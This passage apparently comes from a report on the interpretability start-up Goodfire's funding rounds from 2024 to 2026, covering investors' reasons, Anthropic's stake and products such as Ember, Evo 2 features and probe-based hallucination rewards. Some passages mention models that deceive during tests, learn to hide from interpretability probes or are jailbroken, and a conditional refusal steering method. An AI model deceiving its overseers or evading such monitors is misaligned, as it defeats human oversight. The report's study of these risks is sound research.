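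The investors had probably decided by the end of July. In the podcast, Balsam says that Goodfire has raised the $7 million, and McGrath mentions that Google DeepMind is releasing its autoencoders for Gemma 2 "as we're speaking", which dates the conversation to about 31 July. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire AI raises $7M to demystify AI systems using mechanistic interpretability techniques* reported on 15 August that the round had closed. If the founders began raising money in June, every investor could have read about the May results or tried Golden Gate Claude before deciding. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, used Golden Gate Claude to explain sparse autoencoders to his listeners. He had also invested a very small amount of his own money in the round, so he was not a neutral interviewer.

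### What Goodfire planned to build

Because Anthropic and OpenAI kept their models' activations private, Goodfire planned to find features in models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama family, and let developers search for those features and strengthen or weaken them. It would use one language model to label the features of another.

Like Google DeepMind, Goodfire saved a model's activations and reused them, because running the model accounts for most of the cost of training an autoencoder. Suppose, for illustration, that running the model costs $90,000 and training one autoencoder on its activations costs $10,000. Ten trial versions would cost $1 million if the company ran the model each time, but $190,000 plus storage if it reused saved activations.

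Offering the features to customers was a harder problem. Golden Gate Claude had the same altered feature for everyone, and McGrath pointed out that a company can build a single change like that into the model. Goodfire wanted each customer to be able to adjust any feature. When a customer changes several at once, the edit to the activations becomes a sum:

x_new = x + (k₁ − f₁)d₁ + (k₂ − f₂)d₂ + …

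As before, d is a feature's direction, f is its current strength and k is the strength the customer wants. The server must remeasure each f at every token. Companies usually process many customers' requests together to keep costs down, so the server must also apply a different sum to each request. Balsam said parts of this engineering were still unsolved, and thought the difficulty helped explain why Anthropic had offered only one feature. Because the labs had published the basic method, this engineering was much of what Goodfire could hope to own.

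Balsam chose a company over a non-profit partly because of computing costs and partly because paying customers would show which research was useful. Ho had made a related argument in 2023, when he wrote that donors' generosity would not limit a venture-funded company's growth. The founders thus saw venture capital as a way to expand safety work beyond what philanthropy would fund.

### Lightspeed's reasons

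Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round and published its reasons the same day. Lightspeed's *Goodfire* (2024) starts from the description of neural networks as "Software 2.0" by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. An engineer can repair ordinary software by changing one line of code, but nobody can repair a language model that way because its billions of numbers affect one another. Lightspeed argued that the two usual remedies were poor. Retraining is expensive, and each new example may change the whole model. Rewriting the prompt takes trial and error and soon stops helping.

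Lightspeed then described a third way, writing that recent results from major AI labs suggested that engineers could "map" the brains of language models and make "surgical modifications" without more training. It named no lab or paper, and by mid-August Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published work that fits this description. Anthropic's work fits best because the company had publicly changed the behaviour of a commercial model. Axios had reported Anthropic's May paper under the headline "Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain", which is close to Lightspeed's wording.

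This passage is the best evidence that the labs' results influenced the round, since Lightspeed's argument depends on them. The cost of retraining is a reason to invest in Goodfire only if people can edit a model from the inside. Still, Lightspeed may have liked the founders first and then looked for reasons to believe in their field.

The table sorts Lightspeed's reasons and those in Goodfire's own announcement by what kind of reason they are.

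| Reason | Who gave it | Kind of reason | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers can find concepts inside a model and edit them | Lightspeed, Deng | Technical result | Lightspeed cites unnamed work by major labs |
| Models are hard to debug | Lightspeed, Deng | Customers' problem | A comparison with ordinary software |
| Retraining is expensive and prompting is trial and error | Lightspeed, Deng | Customers' problem | None |
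| Businesses have suffered from AI's behaviour | Deng | Customers' problem | McKinsey survey |
| Governments will require explanations | Lightspeed | Expected demand | No law named |
| Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe | Deng | Safety | None |

Only the first reason depends on anything new. Developers had complained about debugging and retraining for years, so those problems alone would not explain why the deal happened in the summer of 2024. Regulation was more topical, since the European Union's AI Act came into force that August, but a law can require companies to explain a decision without requiring them to examine a model's activations.

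Lightspeed named no customer, revenue or price in its announcement. It left out the cautions in Anthropic's own paper, such as the warning that strong settings could make Sonnet produce nonsense. It also didn't address whether the labs might one day sell similar tools for their own, more capable models. Such omissions are normal in a deal announcement, and Lightspeed may have discussed all of these points in private.

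The word "surgical" was optimistic, since about a year later Ho said in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that Goodfire could steer models reasonably well in some situations but hadn't yet managed precise edits without unintended side effects. When asked in the podcast what a sceptic would say, McGrath had given as one objection that some other method might always work better than interpretability for any given task. He thought this very unlikely, and compared current training methods to breeding wheat by trial and error before genetic engineering. The sceptic's objection looked much stronger after the AxBench results of January 2025, in which plain prompts easily beat steering with autoencoders.

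Khosla Ventures also invested in the technique, putting $8 million into Tilde, according to Contrary Research. Tilde, like Goodfire, was founded in 2024, and it released its own tools based on sparse autoencoders that December. This suggests that the published results attracted investors other than Goodfire's, although the date of Tilde's funding is unclear.

### Looking for customers

Goodfire's announcement gives one figure as evidence that businesses needed its product. Deng cites a 2024 McKinsey survey in which 44 per cent of business leaders reported at least one negative consequence "due to unintended model behavior". For 2025, Contrary Research puts the share of organisations that had suffered a negative consequence from using generative AI at 47 per cent. If the 2024 question was equally broad, the 44 per cent includes harms that interpretability would not prevent, such as an employee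 pasting a trade secret into a chatbot. A company whose chatbot misbehaved could also change the prompt, test the chatbot more or buy a different model instead of using interpretability tools.

Balsam had better evidence from his last job, at RippleMatch, which had to make sure that its software did not discriminate between job candidates. He said it was "basically impossible" to use language models for some tasks because the company couldn't guarantee how they would behave. This is an example of a business turning down a product for lack of an explanation, but it is only one case, and Balsam was about to sell a solution to the problem he described.

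Labenz asked Balsam what people would pay for, and whether they would buy access to software or commission an investigation. Balsam didn't choose between the two, but predicted dozens of interpretability companies serving regulators, auditors, AI labs and application developers, and said that Goodfire wanted to be the foundation for all of them. McGrath said the company would release demonstrations to "spark people's imagination" about what they might do with its tools, which suggests that customers weren't already asking for the product.

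Contrary Research says that Goodfire had partnerships with the Japanese company Rakuten and two AI safety groups "prior to 2024". That must be a mistake, since Goodfire didn't exist then, and the same profile elsewhere connects these partners with a product launched in December 2024. The seed investors were therefore paying for a technology that had recently started to work and a market they expected to appear. In 2023, Ho forecast that companies would spend about 5 to 9 per cent of their AI budgets on risk and compliance, as he guessed they did in finance and cybersecurity, but he gave no estimate for interpretability.

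The founders also had a safety motive, though their announcement put customers' needs first and Lightspeed wrote only of "safe and reliable AI". Eric Ho had explained this approach eight months earlier, when he wrote that he expected many safety start-ups to begin with customers' short-term worries, which would put them in a position to work on long-term risks later. He was writing for readers who cared about those risks, so his decision to leave his previous company is stronger evidence of his motive. That company had raised about $80 million and had roughly a tenth of the Fortune 500 as customers, and he left before he had a new product or investors.

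### Where the team had learned its trade

Seed investors often have little to judge except the founders, and Goodfire's founders had an unusual combination of skills. Ho had built a business and sold to large companies. Balsam had put language models into a working product. McGrath had founded DeepMind's interpretability team and had studied both language models and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program.

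Nick Cammarata, Goodfire's adviser, had worked with Chris Olah on the Circuits project at OpenAI, and he later helped write the 2023 paper on using GPT-4 to label neurons. Goodfire planned to use a later version of that labelling method. In the seed announcement, Cammarata said there was "a critical gap" between the best research and its practical use, and that Goodfire was the best team to close it. His involvement showed investors that someone who had helped start the field took the company seriously. As an adviser, however, he was not an independent judge of the company, and he later joined its staff.

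Google, OpenAI and RippleMatch's investors had paid these people while they gained their experience. The only charitable money visible in their careers is Open Philanthropy's general grant to OpenAI. Charitable money contributed more directly to the method, sparse autoencoders for language models. Ho credited the method to both Lee Sharkey's group and Anthropic when he recounted the field's history for Sequoia Capital, and safety charities had supported several of Sharkey's co-authors.

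### Investors with safety reasons

In his 2023 post, Ho mentioned that a few new organisations wanted to fund for-profit safety companies. Two of Goodfire's seed investors, Juniper Ventures and Mythos Ventures, roughly fit that description.

Juniper is the clearer case. DNV, which later invested in Juniper's second fund, says Juniper invests only in AI assurance, which covers tools for making AI systems secure and checking that they behave as intended. Juniper launched its first fund in 2024. In MATS's *Juniper Ventures*, managing partner Griff Bohm writes that after founding three businesses he has "turned to investing in AI Safety", and the firm invites ambitious safety founders to follow Goodfire's example.

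Bloomberg's *Google DeepMind Alum Raises $14 Million for New AI Venture Firm* (2023) reports that Vishal Maini, the founder of Mythos Ventures, had worked on safe and ethical AI at DeepMind and intended to keep it as his priority. Mythos promised to reduce "baseline AI risk", partly by analysing risks before it invested. But it also looked for companies that very advanced AI would not make obsolete, and its first investments included a robotic stone-carving factory and a company that values real estate. Its backers included Metaplanet, the investment company of Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

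These firms probably supplied a minority of the $7 million. Maini told Bloomberg that Mythos aimed to put between $100,000 and $1 million into each investment. Nick Fitz, Juniper's other managing partner, gives a range of $100,000 to $1.5 million in NFX's *Investing Profile*, with $500,000 preferred. If both firms kept to these limits, they invested at most $2.5 million combined. They bought shares, so their money doesn't count as philanthropic seeding.

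South Park Commons, the community where McGrath had developed his plan, also invested. It knew one of the founders before the company existed, which may explain its decision better than any lab's published research.

### Menlo Ventures and the Anthology Fund

The round had a link to Anthropic through Menlo Ventures. Goodfire's announcement only lists Menlo, but Menlo's *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) describes its seed investment as one of the first from the Anthology Fund, "which we co-lead with Anthropic".

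FinTech Futures' *Menlo Ventures and Anthropic Launch $100M Anthology Fund to Accelerate AI Innovation* (2024) dates the Anthology Fund's launch to 17 July 2024, eight weeks after the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. Menlo, which already owned shares in Anthropic, provided all $100 million. Verdict reported that Anthropic would take no financial stake in the start-ups and that investments would start at around $100,000. Anthropic offered the chosen companies access to its products and research, along with $25,000 of free model credit. So an Anthropic shareholder helped fund Goodfire from the beginning, but Anthropic itself did not invest until the next round.

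Interpretability doesn't seem to have been the reason for the fund. Anthropic listed five areas of interest, including AI infrastructure, consumer products and uses in healthcare and education. Goodfire best fitted another of the five, "trust and safety tooling". The main commercial benefit to Anthropic was that more start-ups would build on Claude. Goodfire offered less of this benefit than most, because its tools needed access to a model's activations, which it didn't have for Claude. A shared interest in the research is therefore a more likely reason for including Goodfire than commercial benefit.

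Balsam said the money was raised about two weeks after the launch, so Menlo must have moved quickly or chosen Goodfire beforehand. It is unclear whether anyone at Anthropic recommended the company. Sourcery's *Inside Anthropic's $100M Anthology Fund w/ Menlo Ventures* names Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and its head of product, Mike Krieger, among those who work with Menlo's partners on the fund. Krieger was apparently also the executive who pushed for the release of Golden Gate Claude. Either of them could have told Menlo what the May results meant, but there is no record that either did.

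Deedy Das, the Menlo partner who wrote about the investment in 2025, gave a simpler reason for it, which was that AI models would soon be everywhere and people would not be comfortable letting black boxes govern their lives. He mentioned no research result that had persuaded the firm in 2024. When Sourcery interviewed him the following year, he said almost no iconic company had come from an investor's thesis, and talked about what he looked for in founders.

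## Goodfire's $50 million Series A and Anthropic's stake, April 2025

Goodfire's founders had a plan but no product when they raised their first $7 million in August 2024. By the time they announced a $50 million Series A on 17 April 2025, Goodfire had software on sale, some revenue and a collaboration on a model of DNA. Anthropic bought shares in the round, which Menlo Ventures called Anthropic's first direct investment in another company.

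### The buyers and the price

Menlo led the round, and its partner Deedy Das joined Goodfire's board. The other investors Goodfire named were Lightspeed, Work-Bench and South Park Commons, all seed investors, and Anthropic, B Capital and Wing, which it had not named before. It did not name Juniper or Mythos, the two firms that had invested in the seed round for safety reasons, though they may have been among the "other notable investors" it mentioned.

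Goodfire did not publish a valuation. Contrary Research puts it at $200 million without citing a source, so the figure is plausible but not well established. If it is correct and includes the $50 million raised, the Series A investors bought a quarter of the company.

Neither Goodfire's announcement nor Menlo's gave the size of Anthropic's share, but Anthropic could easily have afforded the whole round, which was less than 1.5 per cent of the $3.5 billion it had raised in March. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* notes that Anthropic had promised to spend part of that $3.5 billion on mechanistic interpretability.

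### Ember and the free autoencoders

Goodfire launched its main product, Ember, on 23 December 2024. Ember runs an AI model on Goodfire's servers and lets a customer's software read and change the model's features. At launch it offered two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Developers could search for features or describe the change they wanted. SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) gives the example of asking for puns in every reply, after which Ember chooses and adjusts the features. Automatic selection was meant to make it easier to find a feature that changes the model's behavior as intended.

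Ember could also steer a model only some of the time. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini had refused more harmless requests when researchers turned up its refusal features for every request. Goodfire turned up refusal only when another feature, which responded to jailbreaks, was active:

x_new = x + (k − f)d if j > t, and otherwise x_new = x

As before, d, f and k describe the feature being changed, which here is the refusal feature. The strength of the jailbreak feature is j, and t is a threshold. Goodfire reported that this made Llama much harder to jailbreak without harming its performance.

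The method depends on how well the jailbreak feature detects jailbreaks. In tests that Google DeepMind published a month before the funding round, a linear probe was the better detector. A developer could keep Goodfire's idea of conditional refusal but trigger it with a probe instead of an autoencoder feature.

Another demonstration classified financial texts as positive or negative in tone. It used a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, based on three features that Goodfire had labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". The tree was right 75 per cent of the time. A bank could see exactly which features the tree had used, which would help if a regulator asked, but 75 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how a cheaper method scored on the same texts.

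On 10 January 2025, Goodfire released the autoencoders that Ember ran on, announcing them in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Anyone with enough computing power could then use them for free, so Ember's customers were paying mostly for hosting and for the tools that find and adjust features.

In early April Goodfire released two free autoencoders for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that works through a problem at length before answering. R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly ten times as many as the larger Llama model. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, later told Sequoia Capital that the technique scaled "really nicely" to that size. Das wrote that Goodfire was the only lab able to interpret R1. But DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so other labs could have tried, and Goodfire may just have been the first to do so.

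### What Goodfire found inside Evo 2

In February 2025, the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, and its collaborators released Evo 2, a model of DNA. It works much like a language model but is trained on genomes from all the main branches of life. It reads up to a million of the letters A, C, G and T and predicts the next one.

Interpretability has less competition with Evo 2 than with chatbots. Because Evo 2 produces only DNA, users can't ask it to explain its predictions or give it written instructions, an easy method that had beaten steering in tests on language models. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* makes the point about instructions, but adds that steering Evo 2 was considerably harder than steering a language model and that the work had produced only early signs of success.

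The researchers trained a BatchTopK sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of the smaller version of Evo 2, which has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They had tried several layers, and this one seemed to contain the most interesting biology. OpenAI's TopK autoencoder keeps exactly k features for each token, while BatchTopK keeps the k × B highest scores across a batch of B tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others.

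Suppose k is 2 and a batch contains three tokens, with the same invented scores as in the earlier comparison of TopK and JumpReLU:

| Scores | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0.5, 0.3, −1 | 4, 0.5, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 5, 3, 0.4, −1 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 0, 0 |
| 5, 4, 3, −1 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 3, 0 |

Both methods keep six scores, but BatchTopK keeps the strong 3 in the last row instead of the weak 0.5 in the first.

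Some of the features Goodfire found matched parts of genomes that biologists already knew. One group responded to coding sequences, the stretches of DNA that contain instructions for building proteins. Others responded to the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene, or to DNA that viruses had left in bacteria. The most surprising features responded to helices and sheets, two common shapes that form when a protein folds, even though Evo 2 had learned from DNA alone. For one stretch of the genome of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, the researchers showed how these features lined up with a protein structure predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3.

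Biology also gave Goodfire a better way to check its labels. Anthropic had no systematic measure of how often a feature in Claude stayed inactive when its concept was present. Biologists have already marked the genes and other elements in many genomes, so Goodfire could compare its features with those annotations. It used a form of the F1 score, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of a feature's activity that falls in the right places, and recall is the share of the right places that the feature picks up:

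F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature with a precision of 0.9 that finds 3 in 4 of the marked genes would score 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / 1.65, or about 0.82. A feature that is always right but finds only 1 in 10 of the marked genes would score about 0.18.

In an explanation of the labelling method, Mukherjee points out that the researchers started from concepts and looked for matching features, whereas researchers usually start from a feature and try to work out what it means. Starting from concepts makes the labels more reliable, but the method can find only what biologists have already described.

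That matters commercially because a drug company would pay most for something new. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc, said in Goodfire's funding announcement that the company's tools had helped extract "novel biological concepts". Ho was more careful a few months later, telling Sequoia that the unexplained features might represent unknown biology or might just be steps in the model's own calculations. Goodfire's February post describes known biology in detail and presents new discoveries as a hope. A later study, *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features from Evo 2 were easier to interpret than its raw activations in 42 of 55 tests.

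### Customers and revenue

Goodfire had some income by April 2025. Fast Company's *This startup wants to reprogram the mind of AI* reports that the company earned money by sending teams to help clients understand and control their models, and that Fortune 500 companies had been making enquiries. The article does not name any paying clients or say how much Goodfire earned. Das, writing for Menlo, said Ho's previous company had annual revenue of more than $10 million but did not give Goodfire's revenue, which he would probably have included if it had been impressive.

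Ember can't have brought in much revenue. Contrary Research lists prices of $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller Llama model and $1.90 for the larger one, and a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute per organisation. A customer that used the larger model at that limit all year would process about 26 billion tokens and pay about $50,000. Goodfire would have needed 200 such customers to earn $10 million. It could have raised the limit for a big client, but these terms suit researchers better than companies with millions of users, and Contrary Research describes most of Ember's use as research.

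Goodfire described its three named early users, Rakuten, Haize Labs and Apollo Research, as partners, which does not show that they paid. Rakuten was the only large business among them. Haize Labs tests AI systems for weaknesses. Apollo Research was a safety organisation that depended mainly on donations, so if it paid for Ember, some of Goodfire's early revenue came indirectly from AI safety donors. Arc was a research partner, and Goodfire's staff co-wrote the Evo 2 paper, so that collaboration is not evidence of a sale either.

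### Menlo's reasons

Das first noted that people don't understand the models they use. He wrote that models become more opaque as they grow, and that he wouldn't want to fly in a plane without knowing how its autopilot behaved. He told Fast Company that some sensitive work in law and finance was off limits to current models because nobody could explain their decisions.

When Roelof Botha of Sequoia interviewed Ho, he objected that people have often used medicines and machines successfully before they understood them. Ho replied that the steam engine started the Industrial Revolution before anyone had worked out thermodynamics, but that early engines also blew up, and they became safer and better once engineers understood the theory. The comparison supports investing in interpretability, but it also suggests that most buyers will use AI without it for a long time. Opacity can't explain the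 timing of the round, since models were just as opaque when Menlo invested in August 2024.

The new products reduced one risk for investors. In August 2024 nobody knew whether a small company could train autoencoders on large models and offer the features to customers. By April 2025 Goodfire had done both and had also applied the method to DNA. It is less clear how well the products worked. Das wrote of "brain surgery" on neural networks, while Ho told Fast Company that such interventions were still "crude". Das didn't mention that prompting had easily beaten steering with autoencoders in the AxBench tests that January, or that Google DeepMind had lost enthusiasm for the method.

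Menlo already owned Goodfire shares from the seed round, and a higher price in the Series A made them worth more on paper. Its decision to lead the round is therefore weaker evidence of demand for Goodfire's shares than the investments by B Capital and Wing, which Goodfire had not named as seed investors.

The team may have been Menlo's best reason to invest. Das called it "the best team to solve this problem" and named three researchers as evidence. Tom McGrath, from DeepMind, was a co-founder. Nick Cammarata, from OpenAI, had been an adviser before becoming an employee. Lee Sharkey was new to the company, and his career had depended much more on charitable funding than theirs had.

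### Lee Sharkey and Apollo Research's donors

Sharkey led the 2022 report on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture, a company with private investors. Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture $245,000 in April 2023, too late to pay for the report, and the money was for Conjecture's work with a training programme (Open Philanthropy, *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*, 2023).

Sharkey left Conjecture after it changed direction, and co-founded Apollo Research, which Apollo Research (2023) announced on 29 May 2023. Apollo wanted to detect whether AI models were deceiving people, both by testing their behaviour and by looking inside them. Safety donors provided most of its money:

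| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,535,480 | Start-up costs |
| By mid-2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $500,000 | Early support |
| Mid-2023 | Donors through Manifund | $300,000 | Hiring researchers and engineers |
| May 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,178,700 | General support |

Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) lists interpretability as one of the two main subjects of Apollo's research. The date of the second grant comes from Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* (2024). The other amounts come from Apollo Research's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, which also mentions smaller donors who had given less than $200,000 in total. The four amounts in the table total about $4.5 million, less than a tenth of Goodfire's Series A.

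The 2023 paper by Cunningham, Sharkey and colleagues lists no funder for Sharkey. But he had been at Apollo for at least three months when it appeared in September, so AI safety donors probably paid his salary while he and his co-authors finished it.

Two Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume, chose Apollo for the Manifund grant. Hume, who co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, explained that Sharkey and another Apollo founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had published work that "significantly contributed to Anthropic's work on dictionary learning". This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because Hume worked on the research that was influenced and wrote this before anyone was trying to sell Goodfire's shares. He and Hubinger recommended funding Sharkey's work almost two years before Anthropic bought shares in Goodfire, the company that hired him.

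Apollo was still publishing Sharkey's research in late January 2025, and Menlo listed him as part of Goodfire's team on 17 April, so he probably moved between those dates. On 25 January he posted Apollo's work on attribution-based parameter decomposition, which tries to split a model's weights, rather than its activations, into understandable parts. He continued this research at Goodfire, and MATS's *Lee Sharkey* lists the method and a successor among his team's work there. Lucius Bushnaq, who had helped lead interpretability at Apollo, later joined Goodfire too, as MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq* shows. Donors had paid for the early stages of this research, and Goodfire's investors then took over the funding.

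Menlo's case for the team therefore rested partly on philanthropy, but mostly on the salaries that DeepMind and OpenAI had paid McGrath and Cammarata.

### Anthropic's reasons in the announcement and in Amodei's essay

In a short statement for Goodfire's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that understanding of AI must keep pace with its abilities, and that mechanistic interpretability was among the best bets for making models understandable and steerable. He called this "a critical foundation for the responsible development of powerful AI". He did not mention customers or financial returns.

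A week later, Amodei set out his views at length in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He announced the essay on social media on 24 April, and a blogger, Reece (2025), linked to it the same day. The investment came first, so the published essay can't have prompted it, although Ho later cited the essay when Sequoia asked why Anthropic had invested. The essay is still a good guide to what Amodei thought at the time. He wrote that he had become increasingly focused on interpretability over the previous few months, and he thanked McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, for comments on drafts.

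Most of the essay is about safety. Amodei argued that developers can't rule out deception or a desire for power in a model whose workings they don't understand. Testing its behaviour isn't enough, because a deceptive model might behave well during the test. He hoped for something like a medical scan that would find most such problems, and expected it within five to ten years. He wanted faster progress because he thought AI with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive sooner, as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and Amodei added that it was "also investing in interpretability startups."

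The essay also gives commercial reasons that are not in the April statement. Amodei wrote that businesses avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because a few mistakes could do great harm and nobody can set limits on a model's errors. In mortgage lending, he wrote, the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, so opaque models cannot be used at all. He said Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations.

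This passage is partly a tactic. Amodei addressed it to competitors and told any who disliked the idea to spend more on interpretability themselves. A company that cared only about its advantage would have kept quiet. He could still have been sincere about both the advantage and the appeal to rivals, since Anthropic would gain customers if they ignored him and benefit from a safer industry if they listened.

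One of Amodei's warnings fits badly with Goodfire's plans. In a footnote, he compared interpretability to a hidden exam for AI models and advised developers to be very hesitant about training a model on the results. If they train a model until its deception feature stops activating, it may learn to deceive in a way the feature doesn't detect, so the exam would no longer work. But Ho told Sequoia that he wanted to use interpretability to shape models at every stage of training. Anthropic therefore invested without endorsing everything Goodfire hoped to sell.

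### A market signal or a safety purchase?

Anthropic's investment can be read as a sign that interpretability was becoming a business. Anthropic bought shares alongside venture firms, though it could have made a donation or a research grant if it had only wanted to support the work. Its chief executive had named industries that might pay for explanations. Anthropic also knew the technology better than almost any other investor, and it invested even though its own tests had shown by October 2024 how unreliable steering could be.

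Anthropic could judge whether Sharkey and McGrath were good scientists, and its investment is strong evidence that they were. But it had no special knowledge of whether banks or drug companies would pay for Ember, and it had not yet built its own business on interpretability.

Amodei's statement and the rarity of the investment support the view that Anthropic bought the stake for safety reasons. Goodfire was the first start-up Anthropic invested in, and it worked in a field Anthropic had long described as important for safety. Goodfire's product didn't work on Claude, so it had no obvious benefit for Anthropic's sales, but it extended interpretability to models from Meta and DeepSeek, which Anthropic's own team was unlikely to study. Anyone who believed, as Amodei did, that the field had only a few years to succeed would value that even if the shares never made money.

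However, there is no sign that Anthropic made the sacrifice that "safety purchase" suggests. It received shares that could rise in value, and perhaps a closer view of a team it might later want to work with or hire from. Contrary Research lists competition from the labs' own teams and the labs' habit of hiring from start-ups among the main risks to Goodfire.

Anthropic more likely invested mainly for safety reasons, since these fit its work since 2021 and the commercial benefits were distant. The other investors' money is better evidence of commercial interest. Das wrote that Anthropic was "joining us", which suggests that Menlo had already decided to lead, and the round might well have gone ahead without Anthropic. Its reputation probably still helped persuade others, since few venture investors could assess the research themselves.

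## Goodfire's $150 million Series B and OpenAI's approach, 2026

Goodfire raised $150 million in its Series B, three times as much as in its Series A less than ten months earlier. The seed investors of 2024 had relied on research from the big labs because Goodfire had none of its own, but by February 2026 it had two results to promote. OpenAI considered buying the company that summer, when OpenAI's staff were struggling to explain security breaches.

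### The round of 5 February 2026

B Capital led the $150 million round, which valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026), which reproduces the press release, lists Juniper, Menlo, Lightspeed, South Park Commons and Wing as returning investors. New investors included DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, who had backed Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic is not named, though it may be among the unspecified "others". If Contrary Research is right that the Series A valued Goodfire at $200 million, the company's valuation had risen more than sixfold.

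Goodfire had also changed what it was selling. Its announcement didn't mention Ember, the service that let any developer adjust a model's features for a few dollars. Goodfire instead described a "model design environment", a platform that its staff use with a few chosen customers to shape and monitor models and to extract scientific knowledge from them. Goodfire named Arc, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic as partners but gave no revenue figure, so the valuation rested mostly on what investors thought the research would lead to.

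### How Goodfire cut hallucinations

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model makes up and presents as fact. Training a model not to hallucinate is expensive because each claim has to be checked. A computer can check a sum instantly, but a person or another model has to look up a claim about Grace Kelly's childhood home.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this checking by reading the model's activations. The researchers worked on Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models, using about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and marked Gemma's claims as supported or hallucinated. The researchers then trained probes to predict these verdicts from Gemma's activations. One probe finds where a claim starts and ends, and another estimates the chance that it is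 false.

When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma can keep the claim, retract it or correct it. In one answer, Gemma wrote that Kelly put on plays at her family's estate, "Kylemore Manor", then added that there was no such estate. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. The researchers used these scores as the main part of the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a high reward.

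These probes are a more elaborate version of the simple detectors that beat sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's March 2025 test. So sparse autoencoders, the method that attracted the seed investors, played no direct part in one of the two results that Goodfire advertised to later investors.

Goodfire's headline figure also combines several effects. The table shows how much each arrangement reduced hallucinations compared with the original Gemma.

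| Arrangement | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Retrained model on its own | 10% |
| Original model, with probes running and corrections inserted as it writes | About 31% |
| Retrained model, with probes running and corrections kept separate from the answer | 31% |
| Retrained model, with probes running and the best of 32 attempts at each correction inserted as it writes | 58% |

For every 100 false claims the original model makes, the full system leaves 42. Retraining prevents 10 of the other 58, and the corrections themselves remove 13. The remaining 35 never appear because a model that has just corrected itself makes fewer mistakes in the rest of its answer. The press release credited the whole reduction to a method for retraining models, but a customer who used only the retrained model would get 10% fewer hallucinations. The customer would have to keep the probes running whenever the model is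 in use to get the rest of the reduction.

The probes caught 56 per cent of the retrained model's hallucinations, and about one in seven of their flags was false. Of the hallucinations they caught, the model corrected 22 per cent, properly retracted 36 per cent and mishandled the rest. Gemini graded these results and also supplied the labels used to train the probes. If Gemini tends to get certain facts wrong, the probes will have learned the same errors and the test won't reveal them.

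The researchers ruled out some less impressive explanations. The retrained model made as many factual claims per answer as before, so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. With corrections inserted, it made about 7 per cent fewer claims. It scored within about a point of the original model on nine of ten standard tests, and two points lower on the tenth, a broad test of knowledge.

The commercial case depends mainly on cost. Prasad and colleagues estimated that using Gemini to score the first 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000. The probes did it for about $3,800, although Gemini still had to label the examples used to train them. Prompting Gemma to grade its own corrections was a cheaper alternative, but it was less accurate. When the researchers used each method to choose among 256 attempts, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's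 activations contained information about its mistakes that was missing from its own grades. That is a good reason to pay for interpretability, and Goodfire did not have it in 2024.

Dario Amodei had warned in 2025 against training models on what interpretability tools detect, because a model might learn to hide from them. Goodfire addressed this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy reads the text written by the model being trained, so that model gains nothing by changing its own activations. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* describes the hope that the model would find it easier to stop hallucinating than to evade the probe. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, adds that the probes worked equally well on the retrained model afterwards, but calls this "only a first data point". That caution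 is sensible given *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project on a small model that solves arithmetic puzzles, in which adding a nearly perfect probe to the reward made performance collapse.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The second result came from Pleiades, a model built by the neuroscience company Prima Mente. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood, and some of these fragments carry chemical tags called methyl groups. Prima Mente trained Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of DNA and methylation data and used it to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people.

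It worked well, but Prima Mente didn't know what it was responding to. According to a Goodfire customer story, the company had to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could test specific ones in the laboratory and move towards FDA approval. This commercial need is much more definite than a general wish to understand AI. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) calls Prima Mente one of Goodfire's first customers.

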